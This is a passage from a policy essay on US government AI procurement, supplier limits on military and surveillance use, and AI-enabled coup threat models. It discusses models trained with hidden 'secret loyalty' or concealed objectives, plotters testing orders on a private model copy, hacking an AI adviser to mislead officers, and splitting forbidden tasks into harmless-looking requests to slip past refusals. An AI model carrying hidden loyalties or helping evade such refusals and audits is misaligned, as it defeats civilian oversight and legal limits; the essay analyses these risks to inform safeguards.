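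It is odd that the department agreed to a ban on using purchased data in its contract with OpenAI three days after refusing the same ban from Anthropic. Officials may read the ban as narrowly as Carson's lawyer would, which would make the amendment nearly worthless. They may have wanted to end a public dispute, or they may have cared less about the data than about avoiding the appearance of accepting Anthropic's terms. No public evidence shows which explanation is right.

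### Whether a filter may block a lawful request

OpenAI's better argument is that it can limit the model's use technically. It runs the model in the cloud, says it keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack, and has engineers and safety researchers with security clearances working with the department. In principle, its filters could stop the model from producing the loyalty scores even if the department's lawyers approved them.

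The published terms do not make clear whether OpenAI's contract lets its safety stack block a lawful use. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, asked which provision prevails if that happens, and the parties have not published the language that would answer her. Zvi reports that both sides in the Anthropic talks believed an "all lawful use" clause bars a supplier from building filters that refuse lawful requests, unless another term of the contract rules those requests out. If they were right, the amendment's main value may be that it gives OpenAI's engineers a contractual reason to block the analysis of purchased data about Americans. The engineers can apply their own reading of "tracking" before any lawyer gets involved.

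Filters are not a complete barrier either. Transformer cites a report in which researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute said they could find ways past the safeguards of all AI systems. The company's on-site staff may notice more than a filter detects, but the government grants their clearances and can withdraw them, and secrecy rules may stop them from telling their own managers what they have seen. The expert Astral Codex Ten consulted doubted that the department would meaningfully include OpenAI's staff in sensitive work.

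OpenAI argues that a model in the cloud cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a copy on board. Astral Codex Ten replies that a model in a data centre can steer a drone remotely, just as a human pilot does. According to Zvi, Anthropic also thought the distinction between cloud and onboard models made no difference, since fully autonomous weapons would rely on the cloud anyway. Cloud-only deployment probably does exclude weapons that have to keep working when an enemy jams their radio link, but not a model that assigns targets to a whole fleet from a distance.

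### The government's standard clause for buying AI

The Pentagon itself negotiates contracts like OpenAI's, but agencies across the government also buy software through the General Services Administration (GSA), the central purchasing agency. In early March 2026, a week after the break with Anthropic, the GSA circulated a draft of a standard clause for its AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Under the draft, a supplier would have lost most of its power to withdraw a model, make it refuse requests, or see how the customer used it.

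Under the clause, the supplier would have granted an "irrevocable" licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" for as long as the contract ran, so it could not have suspended the service over a breach of its usage policy. The clause would have barred the system from refusing any output or analysis on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The supplier's staff could have looked at government data only where strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to incidents, and would have had to record each access in a log the government could see. This is a sensible privacy rule, but it would also have made it hard for a developer to investigate whether an agency was breaking the limits. The clause would have overridden any conflicting policy or commercial agreement.

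The draft's one exception was that no supplier would have to retrain its model or alter its weights. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use-Rights Requirements* (2026) takes this to mean that the ban was aimed at filters around the model and not at its underlying behaviour, though the law firm doubts the distinction means much in practice. A developer could therefore have kept the refusals it had trained into the model while giving up its filters. Six months later, the D.C. Circuit cited Anthropic's ability to enforce restrictions through training as a reason to exclude the company. A supplier trying to satisfy both the draft and the court would have had few ways to make a model refuse anything.

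There is a reasonable case for a clause like this, because the GSA buys for agencies across the government from many suppliers, each of which can revise its own usage policy. An official who has bought a tool to analyse fraud should not find halfway through the year that the supplier no longer allows that use. But the March draft went well beyond protecting agencies from such changes, because it would also have overridden limits that both sides knew about at signing.

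Industry objected, and the GSA proposed a narrower version on 17 June. The licence remained irrevocable but no longer covered every lawful purpose. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) quotes the new wording, under which the licence is "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order. The licence also covers only commercially available features, unless the contract specifies otherwise. The GSA seems to have dropped the ban on refusals, which no longer appears in Venable's list of the rights that come with the licence.

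The GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. The clause is a deviation from the agency's own regulations, so it applies as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describes three changes to the intellectual property terms since June. All three favour suppliers on balance, which suggests the narrower licence survived. The clause now applies only when the government buys a system in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model.

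The clause still overrides the supplier's commercial agreements where they conflict with it, as it did in the March draft. A developer that wants to keep a limit is therefore safer writing it into each contract's scope of work than relying on a usage policy on its website.

The government can also stop using a model more freely. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, in June it could suspend use "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", and in the final text it can do so "at any time". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed this change in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* because AI tools often behave unexpectedly. But the government reserves the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause does not seem to define. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier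 Foundation worried that officials could use the phrase to drop a company whose model they dislike. Anex-Ries thought the clause still left the government a little room to compel a vendor to act, though much less than the earlier drafts did.

Other parts of the clause could help keep limits in place. Suppliers must tell the government within seven days about changes that materially weaken a model's guardrails, and they must provide reasonable means for human oversight. A system that works through intermediate steps must also keep a summary of them in an audit trail, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The trail is controlled by the agency that uses the model, so it is more useful to an inspector than to the supplier.

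The clause changed over two rounds of public comment, in which dozens of companies and groups could disagree without fear of exclusion. The clause does not replace Hegseth's January order for "any lawful use" terms in the Pentagon's own AI contracts.

### Who holds the weights

The wording of a contract matters more when only the customer knows what the model is doing than when the supplier can enforce the terms. Four common arrangements give the developer very different amounts of control.

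| Arrangement | What the developer can see | What it can refuse | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service run by the developer, with a safety stack | Requests that the filters flag, and as much else as the contract and secrecy rules allow | Individual requests | The whole service, immediately |
| Model on an isolated government network | Little or nothing, unless the customer shares it | Only what it trained the model to decline before delivery | Updates and support |
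| Weights in the government's own hands | Nothing | Nothing it can rely on, because a holder of weights can remove safeguards | Updates and support |
| Open-weight model, which anyone can download | Nothing | Nothing it can rely on, for the same reason | Nothing that it has already published |

OpenAI's agreement belongs in the first row and Claude Gov in the second, though accounts of Claude Gov differ. Zvi wrote in early March, from public and private sources, that its safety stack included classifiers that could block requests, and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. Judge Lin later found that Anthropic could neither see how the department used the model nor intervene. These findings are more reliable because they rest on sworn evidence. They also give some support to OpenAI's claim that other developers relied on usage policies as their main safeguard.

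However, they make the Pentagon's conduct harder to explain. Michael's memorandum of 2 March relied partly on the fear that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation. Four days before he completed it, his department was negotiating an agreement that would let OpenAI run its own model and update the filters whenever it chose. OpenAI can also switch off its service, which Anthropic could not do, so OpenAI was better able to interfere. Officials may have trusted OpenAI more because it had accepted "all lawful purposes" and left the department to decide what is lawful.

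A customer's agreement to let the developer run the model is better evidence than a written promise that it will keep to the agreed limits, because the arrangement would hinder a customer planning to break them much more than an honest one. But a customer that refuses isn't necessarily planning to break the limits. A submarine crew or a unit under electronic attack needs a model that works without a connection, and a ministry may want the weights for that reason alone.

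The difference between the second and third rows depends largely on details that the parties rarely publish. For example, a contractor that has promised to guard the weights may host a model on an isolated network, so that the military can use the model but not copy or change it. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that the supplier usually keeps the underlying model but must reserve any custom version for the government. When the contract ends, the supplier must also delete its own copies, including the adapted weights, unless the contracting officer tells it otherwise. MeriTalk describes those custom versions as the government's property. The government may own a custom version without holding a copy, but where it does hold one, this deletion duty applies to the supplier and not to the agency.

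### Replacing the supplier

For the command in the example, using another company's model is simpler than arguing about "tracking". In early March, Claude Gov was still the only large language model running on classified networks, according to Zvi. OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had signed contracts to supply models for those networks, but the models were not yet ready. Anthropic's refusal therefore hindered the department at first, but less with each supplier it added.

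Suppliers could keep the Pentagon from avoiding limits by changing suppliers if they all insisted on the same ones. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company, and if that happened, the limit on bought data would apply whichever supplier the Pentagon used. But competing companies cannot easily agree on terms. Zvi reports that OpenAI believed antitrust law barred it from consulting Anthropic during the negotiations, so the two did not discuss their terms. The Pentagon, as a customer of both, knew what each had offered.

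Even if every leading developer of closed models refused a use, an agency could still turn to open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that these were about four months behind the best closed ones. Taken literally, that estimate means a determined agency could have the same capability about four months after the closed models reached it, and no supplier could see or stop what it did.

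That estimate probably overstates how easily an agency could switch for some purposes and understates it for others. A model that does well on tests may still lack the security approvals, support and reliability that a weapons programme needs. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and the GSA's clause restricts systems under foreign control. The clause partly exempts models whose makers publish their code and data as well as their weights, but not those whose makers publish only the weights, according to FedScoop. Sorting location records does not require the best model, so the command could probably have switched already for that purpose, with less than four months' delay.

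A state also needs its own hardware to be independent. The administration has requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. With its own data centres, an agency could run open-weight or delivered models without relying on an outside company that could cut off some services, as Microsoft did to Unit 8200. But buildings and chips would not provide a frontier model or the few thousand people who know how to train one. Congress must also approve the request, so it could attach conditions to the money before the data centres are built.

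A state has good reasons to want to be able to replace any supplier, and most of them are unrelated to escaping limits. Companies go bankrupt, get hacked, raise prices once a customer depends on them, and are bought by owners a defence ministry distrusts. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, which would be a long wait if a supplier failed suddenly during a war. The GSA's final clause reflects the same concern. According to Legal 500, it requires suppliers to let agencies export their data in open or standard formats and bars restrictions that materially hinder a move to another service.

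The argument for keeping suppliers replaceable is strong, and it also weakens the case for coercing them, because a ministry that can move its work elsewhere within weeks doesn't need to threaten a company that declines some of it. But the ability to switch doesn't guarantee restraint. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic even though it said it had many other vendors.

Supplier limits can still have some effect when the customer can switch suppliers. Anthropic's refusal made the use of purchased data a public issue, and within days OpenAI had obtained contract wording stricter than the law. But that wording binds the department only when it uses OpenAI's services. If the command ran the same records through an open-weight model on a government computer, only statutes and the department's own rules would limit it, and the department interprets those as already allowing it to buy the data.

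## What changes when AI replaces personnel who could refuse

When a ministry runs a model on its own computers and decides what the rules allow, its staff are the main remaining obstacle to a breach. Somebody has to write the legal opinion, load the data, search it and act on the results, and each of these people can refuse, work slowly or call a journalist. If AI does their work, those chances to resist disappear.

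### How staff have obstructed orders

A refusal rarely stops an order for good. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the third in line dismissed Cox the same evening. But the refusals turned the dismissal into a national scandal, and within two weeks Nixon had to accept another prosecutor. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites this episode as an example of officials checking a leader.

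A shortage of staff also limits governments, even when nobody objects. Davidson and colleagues point out that governments often lack the people to make full use of their legal powers. A tax office that can investigate only one return in a hundred has to choose its targets. With cheap AI labour, it could investigate everyone, or every critic of the president.

Leaks have mattered most for secret breaches. In all four historical cases that stayed hidden for years, the decisive information came from a person who talked. Suppose that each person who knows about a breach has a 2 per cent chance of revealing it in any given year. If 200 people know, there is a 98 per cent chance that it will come out within a year. If ten people know, the chance falls to 18 per cent, and the average wait is about five and a half years. The 2 per cent is invented, but secrets do last longer when fewer people know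 them. In the repeated game, a party complied only if the other side would discover a breach within about a year and a half. Automating routine desk work would reduce the number of people who know, and so could make a breach worthwhile even if the law and everyone's motives stayed the same.

### Coups as coordination games

Open defiance of a legislature or a court needs more cooperation than a secret breach, and a coup needs the most. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others will do. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that an officer can hardly tell whether a coup will succeed, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.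 Most officers therefore wait to see which side is winning.

Coup plotters have to make their victory look settled before they have won. Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that this is why they seize the main radio station. Another tactic is to assemble the top commanders and tell them that everyone in the room has already agreed, so that nobody dares to object.

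A minority of an army can be enough for a coup, as a simple example shows. In a hypothetical army of 100 units, the most willing unit outside the plot will join once it sees 15 others on the plotters' side, the next once it sees 16, and so on up to the last. If the plotters start with 15 units, the whole army joins them one unit at a time, but if they start with 14, no other unit joins. Real armies are less orderly, but Davidson and colleagues mention a coup in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 carried out by 60 troops and one in Ghana in 1981 carried out by ten.

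In the Soviet coup of August 1991, senior officials moved against the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev. They had far more force than their main opponent, the Russian president Boris Yeltsin, but the coup failed. According to Singh's account, summarised in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), Yeltsin's side spread the story, much of it untrue, that soldiers were deserting the plotters in great numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey an order to attack the parliament, so they called off the attack at the last moment and soon lost power.

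Coup plotters can't be sure in advance that soldiers will obey, because a general who asks a battalion whether it would storm parliament gives himself away. Plotters with a private copy of the model that controls a drone fleet could avoid this uncertainty by testing the order on the copy thousands of times, in different words, to learn which wording works.

Orbach accepts much of Singh's theory but thinks it neglects ideology. In July 1944 the German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler, and the officers who opposed them, all assumed that soldiers would not follow a coup while Hitler was alive. Once people knew he had survived the bomb, claims that the army had joined the coup were no longer believable. In Tokyo in February 1936, rebels killed several political leaders, and some senior generals wavered until the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt. In both cases everybody knew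 beforehand whom the soldiers would ultimately obey. Training a military AI system could also let people know beforehand whom it would obey, if the contents of that training are public and people believe them.

### Three ways AI could make cooperation unnecessary

Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could let a very small group seize power even in an established democracy. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. In April 2025, they wrote that existing systems were far from this.

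The simplest danger is AI that openly puts one leader's orders first, which Tom Davidson and his co-authors call singular loyalty. In one of their scenarios, a military buys robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first. The robots will then obey some illegal orders, even though nobody planned a coup. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson added that drones have never checked whether their instructions were legal, so a president could present obedient robots as normal practice. He thought such robots would go against the intention of the US Constitution but was not confident that the text forbids them.

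Secret loyalty is harder to achieve. A developer would have to train a model that appears to serve its customers while working for somebody else. Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI company is the person most likely to do this. He could order the company's AI research systems to build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which would build it into the one after, until a loyal model helped design weapons for the military. In 2025 researchers could already train a model to hide its intentions, but the deception was crude and easy to discover, and the training took a lot of technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. The danger therefore depends on AI taking over most of AI development, so that few people see how the company trains a new model.

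In this case a company executive would be overriding both the agreed limits and civilian control, and the armed forces would probably be the victims. The Pentagon is right to worry about this with any supplier, though the court record contains no sign that Anthropic did it.

The third danger is exclusive access, in which a few people have much better AI than everyone else. Rising costs may leave only one or two leading developers, and automated research could widen their lead. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after AI research becomes fully automatic, better software alone would bring about three years' worth of progress at recent rates. Nobody has yet observed such a period. Access can also narrow inside a company if safety rules keep ordinary staff from using the most dangerous capabilities while executives or ministers demand exemptions.

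A mild form of exclusive access already exists. In 2026 Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking ability, and gave it to its own staff and to selected partners for defensive work. So a private company decided who could protect themselves with the model, though this is far from one person's monopoly, and releasing it to everyone might have been worse.

People with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it to find legal loopholes, plan political campaigns or break into the military's own systems. In one scenario, plotters hack an AI adviser that most officers consult and use it to tell every officer who asks that the coup already has the army's support. That might work better than capturing a television station. Orbach notes that plotters in Turkey captured one in 2016, but President Erdogan reached the nation through an aide's iPhone and crowds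 surrounded the tanks.

Davidson and colleagues do not list warning signs, so those in the table are inferences from how each danger would develop. The last column relates them to the five routes of override.

| Danger | What has to be true | What outsiders might see beforehand | Routes it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | AI can do the work of officials or soldiers; the government deploys it widely; its training ranks a leader above the law or leaves the order unclear | Purchasing rules that do not mention unlawful orders; dismissal of staff who object; rushed deployment in an emergency | Reinterpretation, open defiance |
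| Secret loyalty | AI does most AI development; testers know less than the developer; the loyalty survives in the specialised systems that run weapons | Very little, perhaps missing training records, auditors without full access, or reliance on one developer | Secret breach |
| Exclusive access | One project is far ahead, or a few people inside it can use versions that nobody else can | Long delays between internal use and release; unexplained use of computing power; executives exempt from monitoring | Secret breach, reinterpretation, removal under pressure |

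Singular loyalty seems the most plausible of the three, because it needs the least technology and no secrecy. As Davidson told Filan, a president who pursues it openly and claims a legal right to it has nothing to hide. A company that builds a secret loyalty into a model risks someone finding it years later in a stored copy.

### How much of the work still needs people

No government is close to replacing its army with AI. In February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, though the company had reason to stress this because it was defending a restriction on that use. Automation of desk work, such as the transcription and translation that software reportedly did for Unit 8200, is much further along. The loss of people who could refuse is therefore a more immediate problem for limits on surveillance than for limits on weapons.

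Machines also depend on people to maintain and supply them. Drones need fuel, ammunition and repairs, and data centres need electricity and spare parts. A strike by technicians could ground an automated force within days or weeks. But a mechanic who services a drone may not know its next mission, and a coup can be over before the first repair is due. Robots might eventually do this work. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. They say that matching people at every task would take considerable technical progress. Until then, the need for human maintenance makes it hard to hold power against a hostile workforce but does less to prevent a quick seizure of power.

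Other armed services are a stronger obstacle. A president with a loyal drone fleet still faces an army, a navy and police forces with their own people and equipment, but those forces have to act to stop the president. Davidson told Filan that it could be enough to control 10 per cent of a military's AI systems if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A developer might well design AI systems to do nothing in a confusing situation because that seems cautious, without realising that this helps whoever moves first.

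Davidson thinks it might be too hard technically to spread a secret loyalty through a modern military, which he expects to run hundreds of specialised AI systems on hundreds of kinds of equipment. A general-purpose model that helped design those systems would have to build its loyalty into all of them without anyone noticing, and military contractors might have people or less powerful AI review its designs.

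The AI could also fail the plotters by misreading an order or mistaking friendly troops for enemies, which could ruin a coup as easily as any other operation. Filan raised a subtler problem, that a company that manages to give a model one hidden goal has reason to fear that the model has another. An executive with a comfortable life may not accept a one in twenty chance of handing power to an AI system that nobody controls. Davidson was only partly persuaded. The company could hold back tests that it had never trained the model to pass, and if executives already considered the model safe enough to sell, adding a hidden loyalty might not worry them much more. He conceded that anyone afraid of such a failure would hesitate to rush the model into the military, as a plotter would need to do. But this fear would not deter a president who wrongly believes that his robots obey him, and he could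 still start a coup even if he lost control of them later.

Davidson put the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent and called the figure "very made up". He supported it by imagining two uncertain steps with a probability of about 40 per cent each, which would give 16 per cent, and then wondered whether to count the company route and the presidential route separately. His estimate is a judgment not based on data, and it has no time frame. It also covers only coups. An agency needs less capable AI and fewer accomplices to break a surveillance limit, so such breaches are presumably more likely.

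### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help others break it, a design that legal scholars call law-following AI. This would be a large change for weapons, because current systems follow instructions and leave the human operator responsible for whether those instructions are legal. More speculatively, they suggest that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could deal with an uprising.

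In the example of the 100 units, a few refusals could stop the coup. Suppose we replace the five most willing units with AI that always refuses to join. The next unit will join only when it sees 20 others, so the plotters can't get past 15. Human officers tend to follow the crowd, but a model's response to an order need not depend on who seems to be winning. Automation could make coups harder than they are today, if the training is right and nobody can secretly change it.

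A model that refuses unlawful uses is compatible with the wording of an "all lawful purposes" clause, which gives the government no right to such uses. But under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the government could exclude a supplier for training those refusals into a model, and the court's worry about a model failing in use would apply to any mistaken refusal. A supplier would be much safer if a statute or the contract itself required the refusals.

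Refusals work poorly when someone splits a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless. In the earlier example of the military command with five million location records, one request might match two lists of phone numbers and the next might count visits to certain addresses. A model that sees one request at a time may find nothing to refuse. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also log requests and have reviewers look for patterns later. These reviews can expose a long surveillance programme, but they come too late to stop a coup.

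### Several suppliers, several signatures and audits

If one developer's model runs every weapon, a single hidden loyalty or software flaw compromises all of them. Davidson suggested to Filan that one company's system could control a robot while another company's system could shut it down. The two companies could also test each other's models. These checks protect a military only if the systems are independent. Five contractors who used the same model to write their software could all pass on the same flaw.

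Buying from several suppliers better protects a military against a disloyal one and makes a coup harder, but it also makes it easier for the military to replace a supplier that insists on limits. A legislature can best avoid this trade-off by writing the important limits into law, so that they apply to every supplier.

Another remedy is to make sure that no individual can direct a large automated force. One way is to have each officer command a small group of machines, so that a general has to go through those officers, as generals do now. This keeps more people in a position to refuse than the alternative, which is to let large groups of machines act together only after several people have approved the order, perhaps with a court able to veto it. The alternative suits operations in which hundreds of drones must coordinate, but it is slower, and it provides very little resistance if the leader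 appoints all the approvers. It would be a stronger check if they answered to different institutions.

Audits are the main defence against secret loyalty. Auditors can question a model, examine its internal workings and read its training data and code. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked other teams to find it. A team that could only question the model failed, while teams with access to the training data succeeded. An armed force that wants a useful audit therefore has to ask for the finished model and its training records, which developers guard as trade secrets.

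An audit also has to cover the model that the military uses. The developer can compute a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and store copies of the fingerprint in several places. Inspectors can later compare fingerprints to tell whether someone has replaced the model. But if the developer's AI is far better than the auditors' tools, a clean audit is weaker evidence, because the developer may be able to hide a loyalty in the model in ways the auditors don't know about.

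A determined leader could abolish many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that some of them, such as technically enforced contract terms, can't be removed without another party's consent, and that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. There is reason for caution about contract terms, because a government can threaten the other party, as the Pentagon did with its ultimatum to Anthropic. The point about opportunity is more convincing. The CIA chemist who kept the shellfish toxin said he had already agreed to give it up when someone phoned and offered it back.

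### Who decides what the AI refuses

An official who resigns makes a personal decision and accepts the consequences, whereas a model's refusal follows rules that a company wrote and applies in every copy at once. If those rules determine whether an army moves, the company shares command of it, as critics of supplier limits fear. Their objection holds even if the company sincerely believes the law requires the refusal.

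But training a model to obey every order is also a choice about who commands. Davidson told Filan that a government that automates its military will have built in an answer to whom the machines support in a constitutional crisis, even if nobody thought about it. A legislature should therefore write the rules on refusal, developers should implement them, and outside testers should check the result. Davidson and colleagues recommend showing the complete rules for military systems to several public bodies, and a version without the sensitive parts to the public.

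What a machine does after refusing an order matters as much as whether it refuses. If it stops and reports the problem, a commander who believes the order is lawful can give it to human soldiers, who can then judge it themselves. This approach also gives the developer no power to use force. Its weakness is that a plotter who controls 10 per cent of the force may want the other 90 per cent to do nothing. But machines that fight a coup on their own judgment would be far more dangerous, because a false alarm could start the violence. It seems better to accept passive machines and keep enough human troops to defend the government.

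Filan objected that strict obedience to law could prevent political change. The United States began with an illegal break from Britain, and under a dictatorship, law-following AI would enforce the dictator's laws. Davidson answered that any sensible design would let people change the law, but he accepted that even a careful version might prevent too much change. Law-following AI protects constitutional limits on rulers only where those limits already exist.

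Even under a good constitution, people disagree about what the law requires. Davidson and colleagues find a danger in each of several ways to settle such cases. A model that follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules gives that person too much power. A model that defers completely to a committee of interpreters, or to a court, would let them stage a coup. A model that relies on its own reading may accept a clever loophole that no human officer would take seriously. Davidson prefers to have the model predict what judges acting in good faith would decide. But in the Anthropic cases, federal judges disagreed about the meaning of "manipulate", so predicting the result would have been close to guessing.

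Refusal is therefore suitable mainly for clear cases. Military law works in roughly this way, since soldiers must refuse an obviously criminal order but may presume that other orders are lawful. An order to fire on a peaceful parliament is obviously criminal, but the NSA's interceptions after 2001 were not clearly illegal, at least to the administration lawyers who approved them. A model that had read only their opinion might have gone ahead. A more modest rule could help in such disputes by having the system carry out the order, record it with its legal justification, and notify a body outside the agency. Davidson and colleagues propose a similar alert for requests to help with a coup. Such an alert would partly make up for having fewer people who might disclose an order, provided that someone outside the agency receives it and has the power to act on it.

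## Oversight by legislatures, courts and inspectors

An alert about a doubtful order is useful only if the people who receive it can find out what happened and have the power to act. The United States has at least seven checks that could serve this purpose for military AI, but those with the most access to information usually have the least power to intervene.

| Check | What it can see | What it can stop | How fast it acts |
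|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Only what it orders officials to report | Any use Congress forbids, if officials obey or a court makes them | Often a year or more to pass |
| Budget | Programmes with their own funding, including secret ones | New purchases and data centres, but hardly a new use of a model already delivered | Once a year |
| Hearings and subpoenas | What witnesses and documents reveal | Nothing directly | Weeks with cooperation, years without |
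| Courts | The evidence in cases that somebody brings | Almost any unlawful act | Weeks to years |
| Inspectors general | Most records, including classified ones | Nothing, since they only recommend | Months to years |
| Military lawyers | Plans and targets before an operation | Nothing formally, because they only advise | Minutes to days |
| Testing office | How a weapon performs in realistic trials | Full production of a major weapon until the office has reported | Months to years |

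No single check covers a quick, secret misuse of a model that the Pentagon already holds. A court could forbid the misuse only after hearing of it, and a military lawyer, who might learn of it in time, has no power to forbid it.

### Overseers inside the Pentagon

Judge advocates, the armed forces' own lawyers, advise commanders on targets and review new weapons before the forces field them. A commander can overrule them, but does so knowing that a lawyer has objected. Federal law forbids defence officials to interfere with the independent advice of each service's top lawyer, but it doesn't prevent a secretary from replacing that lawyer. In February 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said he did not want lawyers who put up roadblocks to the president's orders. Ministers are entitled to choose their senior advisers, so the dismissals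 don't prove an intention to break the law, but they may discourage other lawyers from objecting.

Lawyers may also have less time to review weapons. A Pentagon release, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, generally limits legal reviews of counter-drone weapons to ten days. It also directs the services not to repeat a safety review of the same system unless a material change creates a new risk. That is sensible for a radio jammer that hasn't changed, but if a weapon contains AI, a software update can alter which targets it selects while the hardware stays the same, and somebody has to decide whether the update counts as material.

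Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, partly because the services were too lenient when testing their own weapons. Defense Secretary Hegseth cut its staff by about half in May 2025, to 46 people. The administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The office's power to hold up production applies to major weapons programmes, so it may never test a language model that the Pentagon rents or adds to an existing system.

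Inspectors general investigate their own departments and report to Congress as well as to the department's head. The defence secretary can block an investigation that touches on intelligence or operational plans, though by law Congress must then be notified. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. In September a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful, but she did not reinstate anyone because the president could give notice and dismiss them again.

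The Pentagon inspector's office kept working under an acting head. It spent about eight months investigating Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to share details of air strikes in Yemen, and reported in December 2025 that he had broken department policy. The office could investigate the secretary and publish its findings, but it had no power to do more, and he kept his post.

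### Directive 3000.09 and its waivers

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. Garamone (2023), writing for the department in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported that the 2023 update left its core unchanged. The people in charge of a weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, but the directive does not define "appropriate". Kelley Sayler, an analyst at Congress's research service cited by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*, reads the phrase as requiring broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control.

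Suppose a commander sends 40 drones over a valley for two hours to destroy any vehicle carrying a rocket launcher. She has studied the valley and believes no civilians are there, but nobody looks at the individual targets. This could well be allowed under Sayler's reading of the directive. In another unit, an officer spends five seconds approving each target an AI system proposes. The officer makes every decision but probably uses much less judgment than the commander. The directive doesn't settle whether either unit meets its requirements.

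American officials have defended this flexibility. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has only seconds to react, so a single standard strict enough for the drones would make the gun useless. That is a good reason not to set one level of judgment for all weapons, but the department could still set different levels for different kinds of weapon.

The directive relies mostly on procedure. Basumallik and colleagues describe two rounds of approval, one before formal development and one before the forces use the weapon, each by three of the department's most senior officials. Certain defensive systems are exempt. The approvers all serve under the secretary, so the process is much better at catching carelessness in a project office than at restraining a secretary who is determined to proceed.

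The deputy secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Under a law passed for fiscal 2026, the department must explain each waiver to Congress in an unclassified notice within 30 days, by which time a short war could be over. Basumallik and colleagues point out that although the notice gives an expected duration, the law requires no update if the waiver lasts longer.

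On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which orders Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) states that no company may disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on without prior approval. The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit government use of their products, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). By removing suppliers' limits, the memorandum makes the department's own rules more important, but it also orders the department to rewrite one of the main ones. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* does keep commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting Americans' civil liberties.

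A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could endanger American troops and allies, and asked how the department would reduce the risk. A single senator in the minority cannot compel an answer. Since fiscal 2024, Congress has required a briefing on any change to the directive, but the briefing can come up to 30 days after the change, so the new rules may already be in force when legislators hear about them.

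The Department of Homeland Security has gone further with waivers. Its updated AI policy, which took effect in September 2026, keeps a ban on improper large-scale monitoring of individuals. But its chief AI officer may now waive any requirement, including the prohibitions, if the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy. The officer must consult other officials and document the reasons, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. The Pentagon's waiver, by contrast, comes with a notice. Also in September 2026, the department's immigration enforcement agency awarded a $125 million contract for services that would let it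 monitor a million people. The agency says that any AI used under the contract must comply with the policy.

### The AI provisions in the defence bill for 2027

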